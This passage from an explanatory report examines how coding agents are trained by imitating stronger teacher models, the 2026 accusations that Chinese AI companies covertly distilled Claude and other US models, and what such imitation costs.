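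The number of projects matters too. When Yang and colleagues drew 700 trajectories from 4, 25, 50 or 100 projects, the student's score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of projects. Raoof and colleagues found that more attempts at the same tasks stopped helping somewhere between 31,600 and 100,000 trajectories. When they had a model rewrite 997 questions about the cryptocurrency Tezos into more than 21,000 versions, the score on the SWE-bench subset rose by 7.7 points over the same range. Rewriting tasks had not helped overall in their smaller experiments, so it may help only when a developer is running out of tasks.

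Researchers disagree somewhat about whether the tasks need to be real, but the evidence doesn't show that artificial bugs are generally worse. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* concludes that the tasks do need to be real, because training on SWE-Gym's real issues gave slightly better results than training on SWE-smith's larger set of artificial bugs. But when Raoof and colleagues trained students on 10,000 trajectories from each source, the SWE-smith student scored 32.3% on the SWE-bench subset and the SWE-Gym student 27.0%. Yang and colleagues found almost no difference between real bugs and the better kinds of artificial ones.

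A larger base model usually makes a better student. After training on the CoderForge data, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 43.0% and the larger one scored 59.4%. In Nebius' *OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B*, a 30-billion-parameter student reached 50.3% and a 235-billion-parameter student reached 61.7%. *SWE-Dev* (2025) reports that larger students also gain more from additional trajectories. But the four-billion-parameter CoderForge student scored slightly higher than the SWE-smith student, which was eight times its size but used an older base model and far less training data. These experiments don't separate the effect of the base model from the effect of the data.

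### Unverified trajectories and tasks without tests

Most of these projects discard trajectories that fail the tests, so they can use only software with good tests. Shen and colleagues removed this restriction. They pick a function at random and tell the teacher that it has a certain kind of problem, such as unclear code. The teacher makes a change, and then writes a description of it in the style of a real request. In a second attempt, the teacher sees only the description and tries to make the same change. The researchers compare the two sets of changed lines, $P_1$ and $P_2$, by calculating

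$$r = \frac{|P_1 \cap P_2|}{|P_1|}.$$

If the first change has ten lines and the second reproduces six of them, $r$ is 0.6. Shen and colleagues found that trajectories with a high $r$ were hardly any better as training data than those with a low $r$, which is evidence that checking isn't essential. With up to 7,400 trajectories, students trained on second attempts that shared no lines with the first did about as well as those trained on exact matches. The researchers suggest that even a wrong solution teaches useful skills, such as finding the relevant code and turning an intention into an edit.

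This shows that a developer can get good results without checking whether the trajectories succeeded. It doesn't show that failed trajectories are as good as successful ones, because two correct solutions can have no lines in common, so many of the trajectories with an $r$ of zero may have been fine. Raoof and colleagues didn't require the trajectories in their final dataset to pass tests either, and filtered them by length instead. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) takes a middle course, training the student first on a very large set of trajectories in which the teacher couldn't run the code, and then on a smaller set in which it could.

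Because the SERA method needs no tests, a company can use it to train an agent on its own private code. Shen and colleagues simulated this with three projects from SWE-bench Verified, using 8,000 trajectories for each: Django, the mathematics library SymPy and the documentation tool Sphinx. The Django student solved 52.2% of that project's tasks, and its teacher, GLM-4.5-Air, solved 51.2%. The SymPy student also matched the teacher, but the Sphinx student scored 37.1% and the teacher 43.5%. Training on 16,000 trajectories from other projects did not match the teacher on Django.

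This is a very narrow form of local imitation, and it worked about as well as it could. However, the researchers made their training data from several versions of each project, the last of which came from the end of the period that the benchmark covers. The later versions already contained fixes for earlier issues, so the students may have seen some of the repaired code, though they never saw the issues themselves.

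### Agents trained by reinforcement learning

Imitation has so far produced better agents than reinforcement learning alone from the same base model. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 4,500 tasks using only reinforcement learning. The resulting model solved 42.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 49.5% to 59.4% for the imitation students in the table that started from the same model. The difference was smaller with 16 attempts per task, when DeepSWE solved 71.0% and the CoderForge student 78.6%. Reinforcement learning might have done better on a larger scale, and it doesn't need a teacher.

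Reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds. When Raoof and colleagues applied it directly to an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3, the model's score on the SWE-bench subset fell from 5.3% to 1.0%. Training the same model on 10,000 of a teacher's trajectories first brought it to 23.7%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 35.7%. Training on 100,000 trajectories without reinforcement learning reached 39.7%. Across seven benchmarks, the two approaches were about equal, averaging 27.9% with reinforcement learning and 27.4% without, so in this case reinforcement learning could make up for having 90,000 fewer teacher trajectories.

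The best tasks for reinforcement learning were also quite different from the best tasks to imitate. Raoof and colleagues got their best reinforcement learning results from short exercises that ask for a single Python function. The same exercises ranked 85th of 95 sources for imitation, and a student trained to imitate solutions to them scored 6.3% on the SWE-bench subset. During reinforcement learning, the student developed a short routine of exploring, editing and submitting.

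*SWE-Master* (2026) also combines the two methods. It brought the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder to 61.4%. The same model scored about 7% before fine-tuning in the SWE-Gym and SWE-smith experiments, and 40.2% after training on the SWE-smith trajectories. However, SWE-Master and SWE-smith differed in their data as well as in their use of reinforcement learning.

### Longer and unfamiliar work

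Raoof and colleagues also tested agents on benchmarks they had not used while developing their dataset. The table gives scores for five agents based on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. Terminal-Bench, which the team did use during development, has difficult command-line tasks. Aider Polyglot has programming exercises in six languages, and the last two benchmarks involve medical records and financial research.

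| | Base model | SERA | SWE-Lego | OpenThoughts-Agent | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 29.1 | 49.4 | 51.0 | 54.0 | 42.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.5 | 9.7 | 16.1 | 26.2 | 4.9 |
| Aider Polyglot | 28.9 | 26.7 | 30.1 | 32.4 | 27.3 |
| Medical records | 6.8 | 15.6 | 36.2 | 47.8 | 8.7 |
| Financial research | 9.3 | 17.3 | 15.3 | 44.0 | 10.0 |

SERA and SWE-Lego trained on software repairs, and each gained more than 20 points on SWE-bench Verified, but their scores on the Aider exercises barely changed. OpenThoughts-Agent, which trained on more varied data, improved on every benchmark, but by only 3.5 points on Aider. A high score on SWE-bench Verified is therefore poor evidence that a student model has improved at programming in general.

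The large gains in medicine and finance probably don't come from new knowledge of those subjects. The untrained model may have scored so low because it couldn't work properly in the scaffold, and any of these datasets would teach it to use tools. DeepSWE's small gains on the same benchmarks show that narrow training is a problem for reinforcement learning too.

There is less evidence on long tasks, and it isn't encouraging. Of the roughly 200 problems that the SWE-smith student solved, only 31 took it 40 steps or more. The SERA student trained on GLM-4.5-Air's trajectories, none longer than 32,000 tokens, trailed its teacher by 3.9 points when both could use 32,000 tokens and by 5.7 when both could use 64,000. Together AI warns that its students may do worse in a different scaffold, when adding features instead of fixing bugs, or when a user steps in partway through, because their training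 data includes none of these situations.

Models with similar scores on ordinary tasks can also differ greatly on hard ones. Dan and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 94.9% of the tasks in the full SWE-Bench Pro V2 and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 93.2%. On the 51 hard tasks, Gemini solved 58.8% and Claude solved 88.2%. A student model that matches its teacher on typical software repairs could likewise be far behind on the hardest ones.

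## Reported copying of frontier models by rival companies

In 2025, Yang and colleagues trained an agent on about 5,000 of Claude's trajectories and published how they did it. In 2026, Anthropic accused Chinese companies of covertly collecting millions of exchanges with Claude to train commercial models, with coding among their main targets. US government agencies made similar accusations. The evidence that companies collected this text is better than the evidence about how much it improved their models.

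### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and AI providers' terms have long forbidden customers to train competing models on the outputs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, Anthropic told two US senators in a letter of 10 June that people linked to Alibaba's AI lab, Qwen, had generated 28.8 million more. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026), it accused seven companies and gave counts for five.

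| Disclosure | Company | Exchanges (at least) | Period in 2026 | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | MiniMax | 13 million | not given | agentic coding, tool use |
| February | Moonshot | 3.4 million | not given | agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, vision |
| February | DeepSeek | 150,000 | not given | reasoning, grading answers, politically safe answers |
| June | Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June | agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
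| September | Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | reasoning traces, software engineering, long tasks |
| September | Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | reasoning traces |
| September | DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | reasoning traces |
| September | Zhipu (Z.AI) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | reasoning traces, cybersecurity |
| September | Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | new answers to its own users' conversations and coding sessions |

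The September counts total about 190 million exchanges, with 151 million attributed to Alibaba. That report gives no counts for the other two companies, SenseTime and MiniMax. Alibaba's June and September figures cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October by the US think tank SCSP, gives a lower total of at least 44.8 million because it uses only the February and June disclosures. SCSP warns that all these figures are allegations by the provider and cover different periods.

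The counts measure how much the companies used Claude, which can differ greatly from the number of examples they trained on. Anthropic says Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, presented the answers as coming from its own Kimi models, and saved at least some of them for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. A company may also have trained on more of Claude's text than its count suggests. SenseTime, for example, allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

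In February, Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, infrastructure and request metadata. The metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to specific researchers at DeepSeek. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own platforms. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Many ordinary customers also switch to new models quickly, so the switch is weaker evidence than the links to specific staff.

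Anthropic did not publish the logs behind these findings, so outsiders can't check the counts. It also competes with the companies it accuses and supports restrictions on chip exports to China. In its February post, Anthropic argues that the companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on copying and that this strengthens the case for the restrictions. Anthropic can see who queries its models but can't observe other companies' training runs in the same way, so its claims about how much copying helped need more support than its claims about who did it.

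### OpenAI, Google and the US government

OpenAI and Google made similar complaints in February. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested its models' outputs, according to Just Security, an online journal on law and national security. Google reported an attack on Gemini that involved 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare, a similar journal. That is far fewer than Anthropic reported, although the companies may count differently.

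On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, issued a memo accusing foreign companies of copying US models on an industrial scale. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he argued that copying lets these companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026) reports that in July, just after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Kratsios alleged that the company had copied Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful publicly available model at the time.

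The US government made its most detailed accusation on 8 September, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called copying the "critical core" of the companies' AI development.

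In the advisory, the agencies say that Moonshot copied software engineering and mathematics abilities, Alibaba used Claude models and GPT-5 to improve its models' software engineering, and StepFun used nine Claude and GPT models to improve the coding and agentic abilities of its Step 4 model. They don't disclose how they know this. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model OpenAI released for anyone to download and build on, so an entry on the list isn't always evidence of wrongdoing.

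### Replies

Moonshot denied that Kimi K3 was a copy. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (Li Yutong, 2026) quotes Huang Zhenxin, the head of Moonshot's enterprise business, who credited the model's performance to original changes in its architecture and training. Huang said that a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, lets the model learn as much from 20 trillion tokens of training data as it normally would from 40 trillion. Another change lets the model handle very long inputs at lower cost. Even if these advances are real, Moonshot could still have trained on Claude's outputs during fine-tuning.

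Alibaba did not respond when the state-run newspaper Global Times asked it about the June accusation. The newspaper's report, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime. Tian said that distillation is a standard technique and that Chinese companies had advanced through lawful data and better algorithms. Anthropic also accused SenseTime three months later.

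Chinese officials rejected the accusations without discussing particular companies' conduct. A foreign ministry spokesperson called the April memo groundless. On 9 September another spokesperson, Mao Ning, said she had not read the reports but attributed China's progress to its own science and technology (Global Times, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*, 2026). The same day, the commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique, accused the United States of trying to preserve a monopoly, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

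The ministry also pointed out that some US companies have openly distilled Chinese models. NVIDIA, for example, has trained student models on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. But DeepSeek released R1's weights under a licence that allows such training, whereas Anthropic forbids it. SCSP treats this difference in permission as the key distinction between legitimate and illegitimate distillation, though permission does not affect how much a student model learns.

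Some critics replied that Anthropic had taken other people's work too. Chen and Zhang quote Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, accusing Anthropic of stealing training data. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had used. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reports that researchers saw little evidence for the July accusation and pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations.

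### How much text the companies collected

In an essay in Interconnects, written in response to Anthropic's February disclosure, Lambert estimated how much text MiniMax and Moonshot had obtained. Together they accounted for 16.4 million exchanges, and he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange:

$$16.4\text{ million} \times 10{,}000 = 164\text{ billion tokens}$$

$$16.4\text{ million} \times 25{,}000 = 410\text{ billion tokens}$$

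Lambert and his colleagues had used about 20 billion tokens to fine-tune Olmo 3, an openly documented model. The estimate is 8 to 20 times as large, and he thought that much data could meaningfully improve a model.

The result depends heavily on what an exchange is. Anthropic doesn't define the term, but in September it reported both 400,000 requests and 400,000 exchanges for Xiaomi, so an exchange is probably a single request with its answer. An agent sends many requests during one task, and each normally repeats all the earlier text. Counting every token in every request would therefore count the same text many times.

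Together AI's trajectories show how large the difference could be. They average about 41,000 tokens over roughly 50 steps. A request halfway through would contain about 20,000 tokens, which is within Lambert's range, but each step adds only about 820 new ones. If MiniMax's and Moonshot's exchanges were like this, they would contain

$$16.4\text{ million} \times 820 \approx 13\text{ billion tokens}$$

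of distinct text, from about 330,000 tasks. Claude may write much more per step than Together AI's teacher did, and not every exchange was part of a long task, so the true figure is probably higher. The advisory mentions billions of tokens in total, which fits the lower estimate better, though the wording is loose.

Even 13 billion tokens would be useful. That is about twice the size of Together AI's filtered dataset, and training on that dataset more than doubled a student model's score on SWE-bench Verified. The accused companies' models started out much stronger than that student, so they had less to gain from the same data.

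The September disclosures make the February estimate look small. At 820 new tokens per exchange, 190 million exchanges would contain about 156 billion tokens, or 1.9 to 4.7 trillion at Lambert's rates. DeepSeek's position changed most. Lambert had predicted that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model, which was reasonable for so few. But according to Anthropic, DeepSeek made about 80 times as many in two weeks in July.

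### The dispute over copying's share

Lambert's February essay concluded that copying was probably not a crucial factor in the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining at these companies. He allowed that it could quickly bring large gains in a skill for which a company had no training process of its own, and he considered Claude an especially valuable teacher of agentic behaviour at the time. But the best models also need large-scale reinforcement learning, which trains the student on its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the computation, and Claude's text cannot replace them.

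He also suggested that companies copy partly because they are short of chips. A company that can't buy more processors can still pay for text generated on another company's. If he is right, copying is worth more to Chinese companies than to American ones, and companies that send large numbers of queries may do so more because they lack computing power than because they lack ideas.

Millidge goes further and argues that losing access to American models would not greatly slow Chinese companies. American companies pay experts, through firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Millidge argues that Chinese companies could develop the same abilities by hiring experts at home for this work, and that they copy models mainly because copying is much cheaper and easier.

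The agencies, by contrast, infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that copying is central to the companies' work, and say that it considerably shortens development and reduces its cost. The millions of queries a day give this inference some support, because they show that the companies expected the data to be worth its price. But a company might buy a lot of cheap data for a modest improvement, and the advisory includes no comparison between models trained with and without the copied text. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation brought significant gains in coding, reasoning and agentic tasks with fewer exchanges than the companies had collected, but it published no scores.

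Open experiments don't clearly support Lambert and Millidge's view that most of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning. Ficek and colleagues and Wu, Li and colleagues trained student models for programming contests, and these models gained far more from a teacher's traces than from the reinforcement learning that followed. Both teams, however, used much less reinforcement learning than a leading company would. Their results show that imitation can account for most of the improvement when a good teacher is available and the budget for reinforcement learning is small, but not what happens when a company spends heavily on both.

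Copying and reinforcement learning are also connected, which makes their contributions hard to separate. Millidge regards getting varied practice environments and reliable checks as the main obstacles in reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic, companies used Claude for help with both. Zhipu had it write tasks, solutions and tests, Xiaomi had it reconstruct software environments from users' sessions, and Alibaba used it to develop environments and infrastructure. DeepSeek had used it to grade answers.

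Lambert replied in August, before the September disclosures, that DeepSeek's case involved very few samples, which the company had probably used for a minor experiment or to get an internal model started. Using Claude for work such as making tasks and tests wouldn't necessarily make a student model resemble Claude, because the student may never train on Claude's answers. This use is also similar to what any software company does with a coding assistant. Yet it could help with programming as much as copied answers do, since a good set of tasks and tests can be reused for many rounds of training.

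### DeepSeek's R1 and V3

The dates in the advisory's account of DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied from 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but it released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The 12 models include Anthropic's Claude 3.7 (released in February 2025), Claude Opus 4.1 (August) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September), and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August). DeepSeek could not have used any of these to train the original R1 or V3, and the last three came out after the period the agencies give.

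The agencies may have meant the whole R1 and V3 families. DeepSeek released updated versions of both during 2025 and could have trained them on outputs of the newer American models. If so, the accusation may be correct, but it doesn't explain the original R1's strong performance, which first made the company famous.

Copying the older models on the list doesn't explain it either. GPT-4o came out before R1 but scored half as high as R1 on LiveCodeBench's contest problems. A student model can outdo its teacher somewhat, especially if the developer selects the best answers, but ordinary imitation is unlikely to double the teacher's score. OpenAI's o1 would have been a more suitable teacher. Lambert recalls that, around the time of R1's release, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking its reasoning traces, but o1 is not on the agencies' list.

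### Fable 5 and Kimi K3

The agencies also say Moonshot extracted a significant amount of Fable 5's text to train Kimi K3. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, had already mocked the claim when Kratsios raised it in July. According to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi"偷师"Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, Xia pointed out that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that building a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record.

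Two points weaken Xia's argument. eWeek mentions that Fable 5 came under restrictions on 12 June, so it existed at least a month before K3's release, and 1 July may be when it became available again. Moonshot also wouldn't have needed to build the whole model after Fable 5 came out, because it could have pretrained K3 earlier and added Fable's text during the final weeks of fine-tuning.

Still, a month is little time for data to have much effect on a model of this size. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 or on Zhipu's GLM-5.2, because so much filtering, further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning comes after the first use of a teacher's answers. Li Yutong reports that Dean Ball, who leads work on strategic futures at OpenAI, attacked K3 for reducing the commercial rewards of frontier research but accepted that distillation could not explain its performance.

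Anthropic's September report, published the same week, also gives the agencies little support on this point. Anthropic says that only one of the distillation cases in the report involved Fable or Anthropic's more restricted Mythos models. The report describes Zhipu trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills and giving up. In the example Anthropic gives for Moonshot, the requests went mostly to Claude Opus. The agencies may have had other sources, and Moonshot may have obtained Fable's text elsewhere, but the public evidence that Moonshot learned from Opus is considerably stronger than the evidence that it learned from Fable.

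### Comparing the models

If copying worked well, the accused companies' models should score close to the models they allegedly copied, and by 2026 some did. Kimi K3 reached the top of Frontend Code Arena, a ranking for building web interfaces, with 1,679 points. Li Yutong reports that it was the first open-weight model to lead the ranking. But the ranking is weak evidence about harder programming, such as repairing a large system, because it is based on users' votes, and voters may be judging how a page looks more than how well the code works. Earlier imitation models also did better in votes than in tests.

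SCSP reports that Fable 5 scores 163 and Kimi K3 scores 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from more than 50 benchmarks in programming and other subjects. In Raoof and colleagues' earlier comparison of teacher models for coding agents, an OpenAI model also ranked ahead of models from Moonshot and Zhipu.

Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek sometimes answered customers with Claude's outputs. If so, a test run through either company's own service might partly measure Claude, so testers should run the downloaded weights where possible. Anthropic says that DeepSeek selected requests from coding tools in particular. It doesn't allege that this affected any published benchmark.

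### What a narrowing gap can show

SCSP also tracks how American models' lead over Chinese models on Epoch's index has changed, using values it estimated from a chart.

| Date | American lead, in points |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | about 26 |
| January 2025 | about 3 |
| November 2025 | about 9 |
| 2026 (Fable 5 and Kimi K3) | 5 |

Most of the narrowing of the gap between American and Chinese models had happened by January 2025, but the agencies date the alleged copying campaigns from late 2024 onwards. The gap then widened during 2025, while the alleged copying continued. This timing weakens the claim that copying is the core of Chinese progress, but doesn't refute it. Chinese companies may have copied American models before anyone noticed. American companies were also improving quickly in 2025, and the gap might have grown further without copying.

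The gap between Chinese and American models can narrow for reasons other than copying. Chinese companies have trained larger models, improved their architectures, expanded their use of reinforcement learning and learned from published research, including one another's. Lambert also thinks their approach to benchmarks makes them look slightly closer to the American companies than they are. SCSP accepts that some of the gains come from real engineering and that benchmark scores can't separate those gains from the effects of copying.

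A controlled comparison could measure how much training on Claude's text improves a model's programming. A developer would train two copies of the same model, adding Claude's text to the training data of only one, then give both the same amount of reinforcement learning and test them on new programming problems. The reinforcement learning is essential because it might remove or increase the copied data's advantage. The accused companies could run this experiment with the real data but have little reason to publish the result. Anthropic could run a similar experiment with an open-weight model, and it could also publish the scores from the research it has already done.

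Open weights also allow a more direct test of whether a company trained on Claude's text. Researchers could apply Rawat and colleagues' method, which compares two versions of a student model, to successive Kimi, GLM or DeepSeek models. But the method assumes a single teacher, and the agencies list a dozen teachers for DeepSeek alone. It would also show only that a model had learned from Claude, not how much its programming had improved.

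Cutting off the supply of text would be another test. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026), Anthropic reported early evidence that new defences had reduced the data companies could collect by 90 to 99 percent. If that reduction lasts, the agencies' view will look more plausible should the next Chinese coding models fall further behind, and Lambert's and Millidge's will look more plausible should those models keep pace. The result will be hard to interpret for a while, because the companies can still use their stored transcripts, other American models and the best open-weight models.

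## What copying costs

Published prices for imitation models run from $6 to a few thousand dollars, but each covers only part of the cost. Each includes fine-tuning time on GPUs (the processors that train AI models), and some include the teacher's text, but few include anything else. A developer also needs a base model and some way of checking the teacher's text. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, and nearly all pay for experiments that fail.

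### Four published prices

To make Alpaca, Taori and colleagues paid OpenAI less than $500 for 52,000 examples, or about a cent each. Fine-tuning took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100. Meta had already paid to train the base model, LLaMA. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of Alpaca's makers, thought much of Alpaca's performance came from LLaMA and called the base model "a key bottleneck" (The Stanford Daily, *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT*, 2023).

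The base model is by far the most expensive part, but anyone who starts from an open-weight model gets it for free. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million GPU-hours for the larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss. In late November 2026, an H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, rented for about $2.95 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that rate, those hours would cost $6.2 million, roughly 10,000 times what Alpaca's makers spent.

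Two reasoning models from early 2025 had even lower reported prices, but those prices covered fewer of the expenses. The makers of *Sky-T1* said they had trained it for under $450. DeepInfra's *Sky T1 32B Preview* gives the training time as 19 hours on eight H100s. At about $3 per GPU-hour, those 152 GPU-hours account for the whole $450, so the price seems to leave out the expense of producing the 17,000 checked answers from the teacher, QwQ.

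The programmer Simon Willison cited a price of $6 for the other model, s1. According to *s1* (2025), fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven GPU-hours, so a $6 total would require renting each GPU for less than a dollar an hour. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the cost at a few tens of dollars. Neither figure includes the cost of generating the reasoning traces with Google's Gemini or the work of choosing 1,000 examples from about 56,000.

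Shen and colleagues put the cost of their 2026 coding agent, SERA, at $2,000, including both the teacher's text and the training. They based this on 960 GPU-hours at $2 each. That was enough to beat earlier open agents, but their best agent trained on about 25,000 trajectories, which would cost about $4,300 at their own figure of $0.17 each.

SERA calculates that its method is 57 times cheaper than SWE-smith's for the same score. Much of that advantage comes from the base model. SERA started from Qwen3, a free model that was already much better at software repair than the older Qwen2.5 family used for the SWE-smith student. SERA's data was also better. When both methods used Qwen3, the same Claude teacher and the same number of trajectories, SERA scored 30.0% and SWE-smith 25.3%.

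### Checking, reinforcement learning and failed attempts

The cost of checking depends on how much of the work people do by hand. SWE-Gym's 2,438 tasks took about 200 hours of labour to prepare, or about $4 a task at an assumed rate of $50 an hour. SWE-smith's 50,000 tasks took 20 hours, which is two cents a task at the same rate. SERA's method needs no tests.

Buying a rival model's outputs doesn't remove the need to pay for reinforcement learning, which can cost more than everything before it. Shen and colleagues price two small runs for coding agents, SkyRL-Agent and DeepSWE, at $9,202 and $18,360. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists a larger run, for MiniMax-M1, that took three weeks on 512 GPUs and cost $530,000.

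The cost of failed attempts is harder to estimate because few developers report them. Shen and colleagues describe 78 experimental conditions. If each had needed one training run on 3,000 trajectories, the runs would have cost about $13,000 in total, several times the cost of the best agent. Some conditions only tested existing models, but others used far more data.

These costs also exclude salaries. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that a junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, or about $29,000 a month, and $100,000 to $200,000 a year at DeepSeek.

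### A budget for 100,000 trajectories

Suppose a developer wants 100,000 trajectories from Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, to train a 32-billion-parameter student. Anthropic's terms forbid this, but its list prices show what the trajectories would cost.

Shen and colleagues measured SWE-smith's trajectories and scaled them to 32,000 tokens. On average, the teacher generated 7,700 of those tokens over 35 requests. It also reprocessed about 749,000 tokens of earlier text per trajectory, though providers charge less for text they have cached.

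Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.20 for reading cached text, all per million tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists storing text in the cache for five minutes at 25% more than ordinary input, or $10 per million tokens. Fine-tuning takes about 0.028 GPU-hours per trajectory, judging by Shen and colleagues' costs.

| Item | Amount per trajectory | Price | Cost of 100,000 |
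|---|---|---|---|
| Reading cached text | 749,000 tokens | $0.20 per million | $14,980 |
| Storing new text | 32,000 tokens | $10 per million | $32,000 |
| The teacher's writing | 7,700 tokens | $40 per million | $30,800 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.028 GPU-hours | $2.95 per hour | $8,260 |
| Total | | | $86,040 |

The teacher model accounts for 90% of the total cost. The next table changes one assumption at a time. Its higher GPU rate is the median advertised price in mid-October, from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

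| Change | Total |
|---|---|
| Use GLM-4.5-Air, a cheap open-weight teacher | $12,000 |
| Pay $3.53 an hour for GPUs | $88,000 |
| Discard 40% of the trajectories and buy replacements | $138,000 |
| Have the teacher write ten times as much | $480,000 |
| Do without caching | $660,000 |

Caching makes the largest difference to the cost, but a developer has no reason to do without it. *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the price of reading cached text by 75% in September. Before that, reading the cached text would have cost $75,000 instead of $15,000. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic also lowered Fable's input and output prices by 20% in November.

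The biggest uncertainty is how much the teacher writes. A model that reasons at length before every step could plausibly write ten times as much, since DeepSeek's programming samples averaged 7,400 tokens per answer. The extra text also makes the conversation longer, which raises the cost of storing it, rereading it and training on it.

Some buyers pay less than the list price. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. Anthropic halves its token prices for requests that can wait, but the discount suits single answers better than agents, which need each reply before they can take the next step.

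### Paying experts or using one's own model

Human experts would cost far more. If programmers earned $50 an hour and spent an hour on each task, 100,000 tasks would cost $5 million, 58 times the budget above. The programmers would also have to record every command and explain their reasoning. Even so, AI companies spend billions of dollars on such work. Experts can teach skills that no available model has, and their answers aren't subject to a rival's terms of service.

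A developer can also generate the data by running a model on its own GPUs, but this isn't necessarily cheaper than using an API, even if the model is open-weight and free. Shen and colleagues used 0.065 GPU-hours per trajectory to run GLM-4.5-Air, which at $2.95 an hour comes to about $19,000 for 100,000 trajectories. Buying the same model's output through an API would cost about $3,600.

In his February essay for Interconnects, Lambert described distillation as a quick way for anyone to get more computing power. A research cluster requires a large upfront financial commitment, while an API charges only for usage. He and his colleagues used millions of GPU-hours to generate synthetic data for Olmo 3, and relied on supercomputer time and cloud credits that they couldn't have afforded to buy.

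Lambert adds that Chinese companies short of chips can get into a forbidden API much more easily than they can smuggle in and set up tens of thousands of GPUs. Such a company might reasonably pay more for a rival's text than it would cost to generate similar text itself, because buying the text leaves its own GPUs free for reinforcement learning.

### Reinventing a capability

A company can follow a rival without using any of its outputs. It may learn about a new method from published research or employees who change jobs, or it may see that something is possible and work out how to do it. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, several companies built reasoning models within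 months, some of them with several times less training compute.

These followers avoided much of the cost of discovery, which can exceed the cost of the final training run. Epoch AI reports that AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on experiments. But followers still run experiments, and MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on them than on final training runs. A new run might also take three months, during which the leading company keeps advancing.

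A developer that knows how to build a reasoning model still needs good training examples, and a stronger model can supply them immediately. Epoch AI estimates that about four billion tokens are enough to distil R1. It guesses from patchy evidence that distillation lets a company reach roughly similar abilities with several times less compute, and that the saving can be far larger for a narrow ability. When DeepSeek trained Qwen models on R1's outputs, the gain on a mathematics benchmark was equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by a hundred or more, but the gain on GPQA's science questions was equivalent to only a several-fold increase.

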